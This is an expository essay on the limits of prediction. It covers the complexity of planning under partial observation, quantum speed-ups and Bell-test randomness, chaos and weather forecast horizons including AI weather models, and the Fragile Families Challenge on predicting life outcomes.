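Unlike an eavesdropper, who only has to infer a fixed fact, a planner must choose actions whose results may reveal more. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) examines how much computation it takes to find the best plan. If the agent sees the whole state, an ordinary computer can find the best plan in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If the agent sees only part of the state and has a fixed number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. That class, PSPACE, includes every problem in NP.

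The proof turns a logic puzzle into a planning problem. A very small version has two conditions: at least one of x and y is true, and at least one is false. One condition is picked at random, and then a coin toss sets y. The agent sees y but not which condition was picked. It then sets x and wins if the picked condition holds. It can always win by making x the opposite of y, which satisfies both conditions.

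If the agent could see which condition applied, it would make x true for the first and false for the second. Because the condition is hidden, the agent needs a single plan that satisfies every condition it might face. Deciding whether such a plan exists is PSPACE-complete when there are hundreds of conditions and variables, and chance and the agent take turns setting the variables.

Planning is hard partly because there are so many possible histories. If the agent can receive ten different observations at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences after 20 steps, and the best plan may require different actions after many of them. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, even with unlimited time to prepare, an agent probably can't store a guide of manageable size that lets it choose the best action quickly at every step.

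Even a nearly optimal plan can be hard to find. According to *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, fast methods that guarantee one are unlikely to exist for several versions of the planning problem. These results concern the worst cases. The problem with the tiger behind one of two doors also has a hidden state, but it is small and regular enough to solve easily.

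Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that, with no limit on the number of steps, it is undecidable whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. No computer program can answer this question correctly in every case, however much time and memory it has. They built on an earlier result about simple machines that change state at random as they read a string of symbols. No program can always decide whether some string makes such a machine accept with a probability above a threshold. In the planning version, the string becomes a sequence of actions.

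The result also covers exact questions about plans with discounted rewards, where later rewards count for less. But an agent can still find a plan as close to the best as it likes in a finite time, though possibly a very long one, because it can ignore the distant future. If each reward is at most 1 and counts for 1% less with every step, all rewards after the first thousand steps add up to less than 0.005, out of a possible total of 100.

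### What quantum computers offer a planner

An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer using only a polynomial amount of memory, by adding up the contributions to each amplitude one at a time. The simulation may take exponentially long, but it shows that quantum computers can't solve undecidable problems and that every problem they solve efficiently is in PSPACE. If they could solve a PSPACE-complete problem efficiently, they could do the same for every problem in PSPACE, including all of NP. Most researchers doubt this, but nobody has ruled it out, even for ordinary computers.

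Shor's algorithm works because the remainders it computes repeat in a regular pattern. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) lists factoring and other problems for which quantum computers offer unusually large gains. No one knows of a comparable pattern that a quantum computer could use to solve hard planning problems in general.

Even when a problem has no pattern to exploit, a quantum computer can use the search method Lov Grover published in 1996. The method starts with equal amplitudes for all candidates. In each round, it reverses the sign of the correct candidate's amplitude and then reflects all amplitudes about their average, which makes the correct one larger. An ordinary search of a million candidates takes 500,000 checks on average, while Grover's method takes about 785 rounds. The number of rounds grows with the square root of the number of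 candidates, and no quantum method that can only test candidates can do substantially better.

This *quadratic speed-up* is large for a fixed list but modest for problems that grow exponentially. A planner that considers two actions and two possible observations at each step has four branches per step, or about 10¹² after 20 steps. With a full quadratic speed-up, it could search 40 steps ahead in a similar number of operations, but each extra step would still double that number. Error-corrected quantum operations are also much slower than ordinary ones. Finding a 128-bit key would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ rounds, or more than 400,000 years at a million rounds per second.

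*Quantum Bayesian Networks Can Speed up Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025) also applies quantum methods to planning with hidden states, using them to update the agent's beliefs. An ordinary program can do this by simulating many possible situations and keeping only those that produce the actual observation. If the observation has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the program needs about 10,000 simulations for each one it keeps. A quantum version needs on the order of 100 rounds. The speed-up for the whole planner is less than quadratic, and it requires an environment in which each variable depends directly on only a few others. An agent that sees the whole state gets no speed-up because it has no beliefs to update. The result is theoretical, and the quantum planner would reach the same beliefs as an ordinary one in less time.

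If the environment is a quantum system, planning can become harder. *Quantum POMDPs* (Barry, Barry and Aaronson, 2014) considers whether an agent can be certain of reaching a goal. In an ordinary POMDP, this depends only on which states are possible and not on their exact probabilities. A problem with finitely many states has finitely many sets of possible states, so a computer can check them all. A quantum system can be in infinitely many superpositions, and Barry and colleagues prove that no program can answer the question in every case.

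### Better observations can make planning cheaper

Missing information can also increase the amount of computing an agent needs. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, proved that planning becomes much cheaper if every observation is informative enough. They measure this with a number γ between 0 and 1. For any two beliefs b and b′, the resulting probabilities of the observations must differ by at least γ times as much as the beliefs do:

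‖Oᵀb − Oᵀb′‖₁ ≥ γ ‖b − b′‖₁

Here O is a table of the probability of each observation in each state, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. γ is 1/2 for a sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise, and 0 for a sensor whose reports don't depend on the state.

Even if every pair of states gives different observations, γ can be 0. Suppose the state consists of two binary digits, and each reading identifies one of them at random and shows its value. Any two states then produce different readings on average. But an agent that believes the state is equally likely to be 00 or 11 expects the same readings as one that believes it is equally likely to be 01 or 10, because both expect each digit to be 0 half the time. A single reading can't help distinguish these beliefs, so γ is 0. Golowich and colleagues show that, if a standard assumption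 about the hardness of logic problems holds, planning can still take close to exponential time when the only guarantee is that every pair of states gives different observations.

When γ is above 0, old observations gradually stop mattering. Suppose one agent starts with the correct belief and another starts with equal probabilities for all S states, and both see the same observations. After t steps, the expected difference between their beliefs is at most S × (1 − γ⁴)ᵗ. A planner can therefore use only recent actions and observations and still find a nearly optimal plan.

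Its running time is *quasipolynomial*: the exponent grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so the time grows much more slowly than exponentially. Under the same assumption about logic problems, Golowich and colleagues proved that no method can solve all such problems in polynomial time. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) covers a related class of problems, in which a short run of recent observations is enough to identify the current state.

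The guarantee describes growth and doesn't provide a practical method. With 100 states and a γ of 1/2, the formula gives an upper limit of 143 steps to bring the difference in beliefs below 0.01, and there are far too many possible observation sequences of that length to list. Real beliefs may converge much faster than this limit.

More observation does not always make the calculation easier either. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis found that planning with no observations is NP-complete, which is probably easier than the PSPACE-complete problem of planning with partial observations. Without observations, a plan is just a list of actions, and a computer can quickly calculate how well a given list would do. Partial observations allow better plans, but the agent has to prepare for many different histories. The calculation gets easier again only when the observations are informative enough.

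### Processors and sensors

In the tiger problem, a sound that is right 85% of the time gives the agent 0.39 bits of information, however fast the agent's processor is. A microphone that was right 95% of the time would give it 0.71 bits.

Listening again also helps if the errors are independent. Two sounds give 0.60 bits and three give 0.74, slightly more than one reading from the microphone. If the same fault affects every reading, repeating the measurement adds nothing. More computing can help indirectly by giving the forecaster more observations to use, either by showing which measurement to make next or making it possible to analyse data that people previously threw away.

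Quantum hardware can also take measurements. Many instruments detect a small signal using independent particles, such as photons or atoms, and averaging over N of them reduces the error in proportion to 1/√N. Entangled particles can in principle reduce it in proportion to 1/N, so 100 particles would bring the error down to about a hundredth of the single-particle error instead of a tenth. Noise usually removes most of this advantage. A quantum sensor collects new observations, as an additional weather satellite does, while a quantum computer working on stored data does not.

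### Outcomes that nobody could have recorded earlier

Better measurement improves a forecast only if the outcome has an earlier cause to measure. A computer's random numbers usually come from a formula that starts with a short secret number, so anyone who knew that number could predict them. The result of a coin toss depends on the coin's speed and spin. The results of some quantum measurements appear to have no such earlier cause, and experiments based on a theorem John Bell published in 1964 provide strong evidence for this.

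One version of these experiments works like a game. Two players in separate places each receive a random question, 0 or 1, and each answer 0 or 1 without knowing the other's question. They win if their answers match, unless both questions are 1, in which case they win if their answers differ.

Players who agree on their answers in advance can win at most 75% of the time. To win the three cases that require matching answers, they must give the same answer to every question, and then they lose the fourth. Switching randomly between such agreements doesn't help, because each wins at most 75% of the time. Players who measure entangled particles can win about 85.4% of the time.

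In 2015, Hensen and colleagues in Delft ran such a test with electrons 1.3 kilometres apart. At that distance, not even light could carry one side's question to the other before both answers were recorded. They won 196 of 245 rounds, or 80%. If the answers had been fixed in advance, the chance of doing that well would have been at most about 4%. Other groups soon obtained much stronger statistical evidence with photons.

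A win rate above 75% also limits how well any outsider could predict the answers. If the true rate is 80%, quantum theory allows someone with the best possible earlier information to guess one player's answer correctly at most about 87% of the time. At the maximum win rate of 85.4%, the limit is 50%, the same as a coin toss. This limit is the basis of *certified randomness*, in which the win rate guarantees that the results are unpredictable even if the user does not trust the devices. In 2018, Bierhorst and colleagues used it to produce 1,024 random bits.

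The guarantee assumes that no hidden signal passes between the two sides and that the questions are chosen independently of the devices. If some common cause in the distant past determined both the questions and the particles' behaviour, the answers could have been fixed in advance. Most physicists consider this far-fetched, but no experiment can rule it out completely. The first assumption fails in Bohmian mechanics, an alternative version of quantum theory, because the particles' exact positions determine every result and can influence one another instantly across any distance. But the standard form of the theory implies that nobody can know those positions well enough to predict the results better than ordinary quantum theory does.

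## Weather: how small measurement errors grow

Physicists know the laws that govern the atmosphere well, but nobody can measure its present state exactly. Even a forecaster with a perfect model and unlimited computing power would not know the wind, temperature and moisture between measuring stations, or beyond the last decimal place each instrument records. These unmeasured details are the hidden state. Most are too small to matter today, but their effects grow until they determine whether it rains next month.

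### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), an article for the research group AI Impacts, gives an example simple enough to calculate by hand. A ball moves without friction among three round disks at the top of a pinball table. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two disks is 5 cm.

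Suppose two balls travel side by side, a tiny distance d apart, and hit the same disk. Because the disk is curved, they meet its surface at angles that differ by at least d ÷ R. The bounce doubles this difference, so the balls leave in directions that differ by at least 2d ÷ R. They then travel at least the distance L to the next disk, and by that time the gap between them is at least

L × 2d ÷ R = (2L ÷ R) × d = 5d

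An error in the ball's position therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. An error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to at least 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the forecaster no longer knows whether the ball will hit the next disk.

A camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre would allow a forecast of about three bounces. Measuring a million times more precisely, to the width of an atom, would add only about nine more. Beyond that, the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics limits the forecast, because measuring the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. A faster computer would not help, since the calculation is already easy.

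Heninger notes that professional players mostly avoid unpredictable bounces by catching the ball with the flippers and aiming it at ramps that return it to them. People disagree about what such examples imply for advanced AI. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* objects that unpredictable bounces do not prove any limit on skill.

### The forecast horizon

The same reasoning gives a general formula. If an error starts at size δ and grows at a constant rate λ, its size after time t is δe^(λt). The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ, such as the typical difference between the weather on two randomly chosen days in the same season. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives the forecast horizon:

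δe^(λt) = Δ

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

If errors double every two days, the error growth rate λ is ln 2 ÷ 2, or about 0.35 per day. Making the starting error ten times smaller extends the forecast horizon by ln 10 ÷ 0.35, or 6.6 days. The next tenfold improvement adds another 6.6 days, although it is probably much harder to achieve. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes this pattern as logarithmic returns.

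The result depends heavily on the doubling time. The idea of a two-week limit on weather forecasts goes back to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. At that rate, a tenfold improvement in measurement would extend forecasts by more than 16 days. Lorenz (1975) put the doubling time at two to four days, which reduces the gain to between 7 and 13 days. He also noted that errors grow more slowly as they get larger, and stop growing when the forecast is no better than a guess. The formula is therefore most accurate while errors are small.

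Under the formula, a forecaster who could keep reducing the starting error could predict as far ahead as they liked.

### Lorenz's finite limit

In 1969, Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that a fluid with swirls of many sizes may have a fixed forecast horizon that no reduction in the starting error can extend, short of reducing it to zero. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, calls this the "real butterfly effect" to distinguish it from ordinary chaos.

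The atmosphere contains cyclones a thousand kilometres across, clouds within the cyclones, and small eddies within the clouds. Errors in the position and strength of a cyclone double about every three days, but errors in a cloud double faster, and those in a small eddy faster still. Suppose forecasters know the wind perfectly down to eddies of a certain size but know nothing about smaller ones. Errors from the unmeasured eddies soon spread to the smallest measured ones, then to those twice as large, and so on up to the cyclones. If forecasters halve the smallest size they can measure, they add one step to the start of this chain, but that step takes less time than any of the others because smaller eddies change faster.

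The lengths of the steps follow from a scaling argument in ECMWF's *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017), a lecture from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Each step takes roughly as long as an eddy needs to turn over, which is its size divided by the speed of its wind. In the kind of turbulence Lorenz assumed, the speed is proportional to the cube root of the size. An eddy half as large therefore has 79% of the speed, and it turns over in 0.5 ÷ 0.79, or 0.63, of the time. If the first halving buys one day, all possible halvings together buy

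1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 days

| Number of halvings | Total gain if each buys 0.63 times as much as the last | Total gain if each buys the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 days | 1 day |
| 2 | 1.6 days | 2 days |
| 3 | 2.0 days | 3 days |
| 5 | 2.4 days | 5 days |
| 10 | 2.7 days | 10 days |
| Infinitely many | 2.7 days | No limit |

Halving the smallest measured scale ten times reduces it from 10 kilometres to about 10 metres, which achieves almost all of the possible gain from finer measurement.

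The argument applies to computing as well as measurement. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes, about 10 kilometres wide in the best global models, and treat the air inside each box as uniform. Even with perfect observations, a model therefore leaves out everything smaller than a box. Palmer illustrates the effect of smaller boxes with a simpler factor of one half, meaning that each halving of the box width adds half as many days as the step before. If a model can forecast 7 days ahead, halving the boxes extends this to 10.5 days, halving them again extends it to 12.25, and further halvings bring it closer to a limit of 14.

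### The assumption about turbulence

The limit depends on how the wind's energy is divided among eddies of different sizes. Meteorologists describe this with the wavenumber k, which is high for small eddies and low for large ones. If E(k) is the energy at wavenumber k, the ECMWF lecture gives the time for one step as

τ(k) = k^(−3/2) × E(k)^(−1/2)

Suppose E(k) is proportional to k^(−p). Doubling k, which halves the size of the eddies, then multiplies the time by 2^(−(3−p)/2). Lorenz used a p of 5/3, the standard value for three-dimensional turbulence, which gives the factor of 0.63. If p is 3, the factor is 1 and each halving adds the same amount of time, so the total has no finite limit.

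According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's model is that he set p to 5/3 for large weather systems, where both theory and observations fit a value of 3 better. His equation also described a two-dimensional flow. But the sum stays finite as long as p is below 3 for the smallest eddies, and aircraft measurements show a value near 5/3 at scales below a few hundred kilometres. Correcting p for the large systems could therefore change the forecast limit without removing it.

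*Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) uses equations for a two-dimensional fluid without friction to argue that interactions among many eddies can make large-scale motion more predictable, the opposite of what Lorenz concluded. The real atmosphere is only roughly two-dimensional, and only at large scales.

Nobody has proved that the full Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion have a finite limit on how far ahead they can be used to predict. The question is related to one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize problems. Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) conclude in *The real butterfly effect*, from simulations and past weather forecasts, that the effect probably occurs in the atmosphere but only some of the time, so that on some days small errors hardly spread.

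The smallest eddies may also matter less in practice than Lorenz's argument suggests. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that, in a model with a p of 5/3, a very small percentage error in the large-scale winds harms a forecast about as much as a large percentage error in the small-scale winds. No observing system measures the large-scale winds perfectly, so errors in them would usually spoil a forecast before errors in the smallest eddies could.

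### How much of the limit forecasts already use

Researchers estimate the limit of weather prediction by running a detailed model of the atmosphere twice from almost identical starting points. They treat one run as the real weather and the other as the forecast, and measure how long the two stay similar. Because both runs use the same model, any loss of accuracy comes from the tiny difference at the start.

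In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Zhang, Sun and colleagues ran twin forecasts, which start from slightly different conditions, in an American model with a resolution of 3 kilometres. They also used a set of forecasts from ECMWF's 9-kilometre model. They estimated that forecasts of a particular day's weather outside the tropics are useful up to about 10 days ahead. They found that making the starting errors ten times smaller would extend this range by as much as 5 days, but would help much less with small features such as thunderstorms. Current forecasts therefore cover about two thirds of an estimated 15-day limit. If a tenfold reduction in error gains 5 days, errors double about every day and a half.

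Other twin experiments give somewhat longer limits of about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them. *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations* (Judt, 2018) describes its results as an upper bound because the experiment leaves out model errors and realistically sized errors in the starting conditions. But the experiments measure how fast errors grow in a simulated atmosphere, so the true limit is different if small errors spread faster or slower in the real one.

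In Penn State's *Predictability limit*, a news article about the study, Zhang says that gaining the remaining days would require better models, more observations, and better methods for combining the two. Some of the loss in today's forecasts therefore comes from the computation limit, although nobody has measured exactly how much.

Forecasters express the remaining uncertainty as probabilities. They run an *ensemble*, typically 50 forecasts from slightly different starting points that all fit the observations. Each run represents one possible hidden state, and together the runs approximate the forecasters' belief. If 40 of the 50 runs produce rain, the forecast is roughly an 80% chance of rain. The ensemble also shows how predictable the weather currently is, because runs started on some days stay close together for two weeks, while runs started on other days separate within a few days.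 Palmer (2018), in *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*, points out the paradox that forecasting within the "limit of deterministic predictability" has itself become probabilistic.

These probabilities are useful even when the outcome is far from certain. Aid agencies used to send food and medicine only after a disaster. Some now send supplies as soon as the forecast probability of extreme weather exceeds a threshold they chose in advance.

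### What AI weather models changed

Since 2022, neural networks trained on past weather have caught up with physics-based models. Most learn from about 40 years of *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physics-based model. The network learns to predict the state of the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead, then uses its own output as the next input to make longer forecasts. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best networks beat the best physics-based models on many common measures and need far less computing to run.

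Neural networks and physics-based models can start from the same description of today's weather. When the networks then forecast better, some of the physics-based models' inaccuracy must come from the models themselves, not only from missing observations. Earlier researchers had not expected the networks to do better. One estimate was that forecasting from past weather alone would take 10³⁰ years of data.

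However, the networks have not extended the two-week limit by much. Meteorologists often call a forecast useful while its anomaly correlation is above 0.6, meaning that its predicted departures from normal weather still match the real ones fairly well. By this measure, Huawei's Pangu-Weather network is useful for 9.3 days. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine leading networks for a simulated year. They did well up to about 15 days, but over longer periods some produced impossible values, drifted away from realistic weather or failed to reproduce the seasons. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also cite evidence that networks do worse than physics-based models on record-breaking extremes, which are by definition missing from the training data.

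### Networks without a butterfly effect

In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig tested whether Pangu-Weather reproduces the rapid growth of tiny errors. They took a realistic difference between two starting states and divided it by 1,000. In a physics-based model, the reduced error grew by several orders of magnitude within a day or two, which erased most of the benefit of the better start. In Pangu-Weather, it grew at the same slow rate as a large error. Since errors in Pangu-Weather double about once a day, a start 1,000 times more accurate would extend its forecast by about 10 days, and a start a million times more accurate would extend it by about 20. Error growth in Pangu-Weather therefore implies no final limit on how far ahead it could forecast with better measurements.

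Palmer argues that the network could not have learned the effect because its training data contain no examples of a tiny error growing. In real observations, the errors at the smallest scales are already as large as they can get. He concludes that forecasters should use AI with caution. Selz and Craig later found the same behaviour in networks with very different designs.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues traced the missing butterfly effect to the coarseness of the training data, which they suggest also explains why the networks forecast so well. They used the Lorenz 96 equations, with 8 slow variables that represent large weather patterns and 256 fast ones that represent small eddies. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. A network with the same design, trained on all the variables at short intervals, did show rapid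 error growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. The first network had learned the average influence of the eddies without tracking each one.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hour. The 24-hour version's forecasts are useful for 9.3 days. The 1-hour version shows rapid growth of tiny errors, but its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days. It also takes 24 times as many steps, which gives its own errors more chances to build up, and it produces small-scale detail that is barely present in the real data. The researchers therefore don't claim that it reproduces the real butterfly effect.

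Another of their experiments shows how much the learned atmosphere differs from the real one. They trained a network to run the weather backwards, and its reconstructions were useful up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days ahead for forecasts. A physics-based model can't do this because friction smooths out small differences as time moves forward, so running the equations backwards makes tiny errors grow rapidly. The networks' slow error growth is therefore weak evidence about how far ahead anyone could forecast the real atmosphere.

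### Starting conditions tuned in hindsight

The most direct challenge to the two-week limit comes from Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They used GraphCast, a network from Google DeepMind, and asked whether slightly different starting conditions would have led to better forecasts:

1. They started GraphCast from the reanalysis for a given date and let it produce a forecast.
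2. They compared the forecast with the weather that actually followed.
3. They calculated how each number in the starting conditions had affected the error, and changed all of them slightly to reduce it.
4. They repeated this many times, first for a short forecast and then for longer and longer ones.

Researchers adjusted the starting conditions of weather forecasts to fit the weather that followed. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this reduced the average error on day 10 by 86%, and every forecast improved by at least 77%. For 61 of the dates, they fitted the starting conditions to 32 days of later weather. Those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in measuring the atmosphere, so observations on the starting day could not have ruled out the adjusted conditions.

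But a forecaster could not have found these conditions on the starting day, because the method uses the weather of the following weeks to choose them. Similarly, each bounce of the pinball magnifies differences in its starting position that were too small to see, so someone who has watched ten bounces can work backwards and calculate where the ball started to within a few billionths of a metre. They can do this only after the bounces they wanted to forecast have already happened.

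Weather services already adjust their starting conditions to fit observations, but they can use only observations made before they issue the forecast. Waiting for more data would not make the tuned runs useful, because their error on day 15 was about the same as that of an ordinary forecast on day 5. A forecaster who had waited 15 days would do better to start a new forecast from the latest observations.

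Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that they cannot find such conditions in real time. They claim only that the conditions exist, which would be surprising if small eddies made all forecasts useless after two weeks. They suggest that errors in small eddies may affect large weather patterns only weakly. In support, they point out that the average change strengthens the circulation of air between the equator and the subtropics, which the reanalysis seems to underestimate when compared with weather balloon measurements. But adding this average change to every starting point reduces the error by only 1 to 2%, so most of the improvement comes from changes specific to each date.

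The tuning may also have compensated for GraphCast's own faults. If the tuning had found the true state of the atmosphere, other models should have benefited about as much. Vonich and Hakim gave the tuned conditions to Pangu-Weather, and its error fell by 21% on day 4, when it benefited most. GraphCast's error fell by 62% on the same day. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the tuned information, which may explain some of the difference.

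A follow-up study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), weakens the original claim further. Vonich and Hakim left the starting conditions alone and tuned GraphCast itself, separately for each of 36 dates. With 90,112 adjustable numbers, about 0.25% as many as GraphCast contains, they reduced the day-10 error by 86%. With only 1,536, they reduced it by 71%. The laws of physics do not change from one date to the next, so at least some of this improvement probably comes from fitting the model to the known weather on each date. An improvement of the same size from tuning the starting conditions is therefore poor evidence that the tuned conditions were correct.

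They then tuned both together and accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The changes that passed this test reduced GraphCast's error by 31% on their own, compared with 79% without the test. Pangu-Weather's improvement rose from 14% to 21%. These starting conditions are probably closer to the truth, although the two networks learned from the same reanalysis and may share its errors. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure their 30-day results show a longer limit on predicting the atmosphere, because they can't separate real skill from overfitting.

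A convincing test would choose the starting conditions using only earlier observations, then score the forecasts on weather that came afterwards.

### Averages, seasons and climate

When the details of a chaotic system become unpredictable, its statistics often remain predictable. Simulating many pinball launches could show what share of balls will still be among the disks after five bounces, even though nobody can predict which disk a particular ball will hit on its twentieth. Nobody can forecast the weather in Chicago on a particular day next July, but that day will almost certainly be warmer than a day in January.

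Averages are easier to forecast partly because daily ups and downs cancel out. Suppose a warm ocean raises a region's expected temperature by 1°C for a whole season, while single days vary around the expected value with a standard deviation of 4°C. The chance that a given day is warmer than normal is 60%, and the expected log loss is 0.97 bits, barely better than the 1 bit of a coin toss. If the season's 90 days vary as much as 16 independent ones would, the standard deviation of their average is 4 ÷ √16, or 1°C. The same fact about the ocean then gives an 84% chance that the season as a whole is warmer than normal, and the expected loss falls to 0.63 bits.

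A long-range forecast also needs something that changes slowly enough to measure in advance. The ocean is the most important example, because it stores heat for months. ECMWF reports that its systems can forecast the sea temperatures linked to El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, months ahead. They can also forecast the overall number and strength of tropical storms in an ocean basin that far ahead, but not the path of any one storm. In 2013, ECMWF's forecasts of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of rain and wind that moves slowly around the tropics, were useful for about 27 days.

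Between two weeks and two months ahead, the starting conditions have lost most of their value and the slow influences are still weak. *ChaosBench* (2024) found that ECMWF's ensemble beats long-run averages for only about 15 to 20 days. Several groups have tried to improve on this with AI:

- *A Physics-Guided AI Cascaded Corrector Model Significantly Extends Madden-Julian Oscillation Prediction Skill* (2025) describes a network that corrects the output of three existing forecasting systems and adds two to eight days of useful forecasts of the oscillation.
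- *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) addresses the shortage of past cases. It uses one AI model to simulate more than 10,000 years of weather, then trains a second on the results to forecast weeks ahead in a single step. The second model does about as well as ECMWF's system.
- Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, trained a network to forecast only the slowly changing parts of the atmosphere. It matches ECMWF's ensemble overall and beats it on several measures five to six weeks ahead.

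Dong and Mengaldo argue that other AI models do badly at this range largely because their training rewards them for predicting small details that nobody can know so far ahead. Dong and Mengaldo's network does better by ignoring those details, as a forecaster should when details carry no usable information. But matching or beating ECMWF's ensemble at this range is a fairly modest achievement, since the ensemble has little skill left.

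Climate forecasts take averaging further. Science of Doom's *Natural Variability and Chaos* (2014) quotes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's definition of climate as the statistics of weather, traditionally over 30 years. These statistics depend on sunlight, greenhouse gases and other conditions that affect every possible course of the weather. A model can therefore estimate how much doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet even though it can't forecast the weather three weeks ahead. The estimate still has errors, partly because models represent clouds imperfectly, but measuring today's wind more exactly would do little to reduce them.

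Heninger and Johnson describe two cases in which a chaotic system's statistics can be unpredictable too. Some chaotic systems can settle into any of several long-term patterns, and a small difference at the start may decide which. In others, the statistics change unpredictably over time. A forecaster then can't rely on long-run frequencies, because past records may describe a pattern that the system has already left.

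## Life outcomes: how little thousands of facts about a person predict

Meteorologists can simulate the same two weeks from two nearly identical starting points and see how the results diverge. Nobody has equations for simulating a person's life, so forecasters have to learn from what happened to other people. A poor forecast may therefore mean that nobody recorded the decisive facts, or that the forecaster had too few similar lives to learn from.

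### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known test took place in 2017, before today's large language models. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) used data from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Interviewers questioned the parents at the birth and when the child was 1, 3, 5 and 9. Later they also questioned teachers and the children, visited homes and tested the children's vocabulary. This produced 12,942 variables for each of 4,242 families, although about 73% of the entries were blank, partly because many questions applied only to some families. The organisers removed genetic and geographic data to protect privacy.

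The researchers had also collected data when the children were 15, which outsiders had not yet seen. Salganik and colleagues chose six outcomes from it: the child's grade point average (GPA), the child's grit, the family's material hardship, whether the family had lost its home for not paying rent or mortgage, whether the main caregiver had been laid off, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training. They released the outcomes for half of the families so that teams could train their models. They used another eighth for a public leaderboard and kept the last three eighths hidden until the end. 160 teams submitted valid predictions.

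The organisers scored them with R², which compares a model's squared errors with those of someone who predicts the average of the training data for everyone:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared errors when always predicting the average)

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average has an R² of 0. For a yes-or-no outcome, the mean squared error is the Brier score, so R² is the fraction by which the model lowers the Brier score compared with predicting the average.

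The best R² was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for GPA and between 0.03 and 0.06 for each of the other four outcomes. GPA ranged from 1 to 4, and predicting the average for every child gave a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 0.65 points. An R² of 0.19 reduces that to 0.59.

Salganik and colleagues compared the submitted models with a simple regression that used only four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and her education, all recorded at the birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, when the child was 9. The best submissions were only somewhat better than this regression, and many submissions were worse.

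For rare events, a model with a low R² can still be useful. About 6% of the families had been evicted. Suppose a model correctly gave half of the families an 8% risk and the other half a 4% risk. A charity could use these estimates to decide where to offer help, but the model's R² would be less than 0.01. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* proposes a score, based on betting, that is easier to compare between rare and common outcomes.

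### Why agreement does not prove a limit

The teams used very different methods but made similar predictions. For every outcome, the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth, and combining submissions did not substantially improve the predictions. In an interview with Maffeo and Rudin, Salganik said that if he alone had failed, people could have blamed his skill or choice of method, but when hundreds of researchers fail, accurate prediction might not be possible.

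But different methods can also make matching predictions because they all fail in the same way. If 160 teams tried to predict the digits of an RSA private key from the public key, they would all do about as well as guessing, even though the public key determines every digit. Young's eight neural networks likewise produced matching forecasts that one more toss could have improved.

All the teams in the Challenge learned from the same small sample. Only 1,165 of the training families had a recorded GPA, while the 12,942 variables form about 84 million pairs. Suppose one pair of answers, taken together, accounts for 1% of the variation in grades. In a sample this small, more than 50,000 irrelevant pairs would appear to account for at least as much by chance. Twenty such genuine pairs, if independent, would together account for 20% of the variation, slightly more than the best model did. But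 a team would have almost no chance of identifying them without outside knowledge of which pairs to try.

The teams also largely agreed on which families were hard to predict, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. When only 6% of families lose their homes, every sensible forecast is low, so every team has a large error for the families who lose theirs. Similarly, the grades that were hardest to predict were mostly unusually high or low.

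The scores show that the information limit for grades, given these variables, is at most about 81% of the variation, apart from sampling error, but not how far below that it is. Sara McLanahan, who had helped lead the family study since the late 1990s, told her university's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack important variables. She thought it was too early to know which.

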